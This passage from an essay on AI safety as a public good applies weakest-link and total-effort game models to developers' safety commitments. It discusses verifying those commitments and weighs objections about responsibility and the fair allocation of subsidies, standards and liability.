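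The paper recommends matching the lowest investment for weakest-link goods and the average of the others' investments, rounded down, for total-effort goods. For example, suppose four firms can each invest up to 10 units, and each unit costs the investor 1 and pays 0.4 to every firm. If all four invest 10, each nets 6. If three invest 10 unconditionally, the fourth can invest nothing and net 12. But if those three have promised to match the average and the fourth invests nothing, their investments fall from 10 to 6, 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. The fourth firm then gets nothing, so it does better by joining.

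The paper assumes identical players who know everything about the game. It also assumes that when several outcomes satisfy the rules, each player judges the rules by the outcome it likes best. Without that optimism, four firms that all promise to match one another could invest nothing and still keep their promises. The low-stakes developer in the weakest-link example would promise to match the others only up to 0.69, so unequal stakes still call for a subsidy or a legal standard.

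The code can't measure how carefully a laboratory tests its models. Suppose three high-stakes developers each supply 2.30 units because the low-stakes one falsely claims to have done the same. It has supplied only 0.69, so each of the three gets 2.70 instead of the 4.31 it would have had if it had known. Under an exact weakest-link rule, the low-stakes developer gains nothing from this lie unless it also collects a subsidy. Under a total-effort rule, it gains directly from lying, because it benefits from the others' work even if it does none.

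Safety commitments therefore need someone who can verify the work. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in 2026 could do some of this, but they would have to use the same measures at every company. Otherwise, each developer could claim to have matched the others by its own definition.

### Who is responsible, and who pays

One objection is that the language of public goods dilutes the responsibility of the companies that create the risk. Calling a dangerous model a "shortage of safety" makes it sound as if everyone had failed equally, and a leading developer can say it would be more careful if its rivals were. Askell and colleagues give this objection some support. They analyse companies as if profit were their only motive, but warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

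The reply is that an incentive to do something isn't an excuse for doing it, and the aggregation rules can help identify bad excuses. "Our restraint would achieve nothing" is true only under a rule close to exact weakest-link. If each developer creates its own separate risk, each can reduce the total by being more careful, whatever the others do. Varian's rules also don't spread responsibility evenly, since under total effort the entire fine can fall on one company. But the objection still applies when a developer classifies its own situation, because it gains by describing every risk as a weakest-link problem.

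Another objection is that a good result for the group can obscure who bears the burden of a remedy. In the four-developer example, a due-care standard and a subsidy produce the same efforts and the same total payoff, but the standard leaves the low-stakes developer 0.64 worse off, while the subsidy can leave it better off. Similarly, two of the minimums in the backfiring model lead to a safety level of 1, but the specialist gets 0 under one and 0.25 under the other.

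A low value can also reflect a lack of money. A small laboratory or a poor country may care a great deal about security but have little to spend on it. The formula treats it the same as a rich company that doesn't care, and adding up the values gives more weight to the preferences of the rich.

Defenders of the approach can answer that writing down each actor's payoff reveals the unequal burden, which payments can then correct. That is a good answer if somebody makes the payments, but the formulas don't determine who ought to pay. It seems fair to help an actor that can't afford the required care, and to hold an actor liable if it can afford that care but profits from neglecting it. Subsidising the second actor would reward it for endangering others. Some remedies can take account of this difference from the start. Trout, for example, suggests that if smaller developers also have to buy insurance,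 the amount could depend on how active they are.
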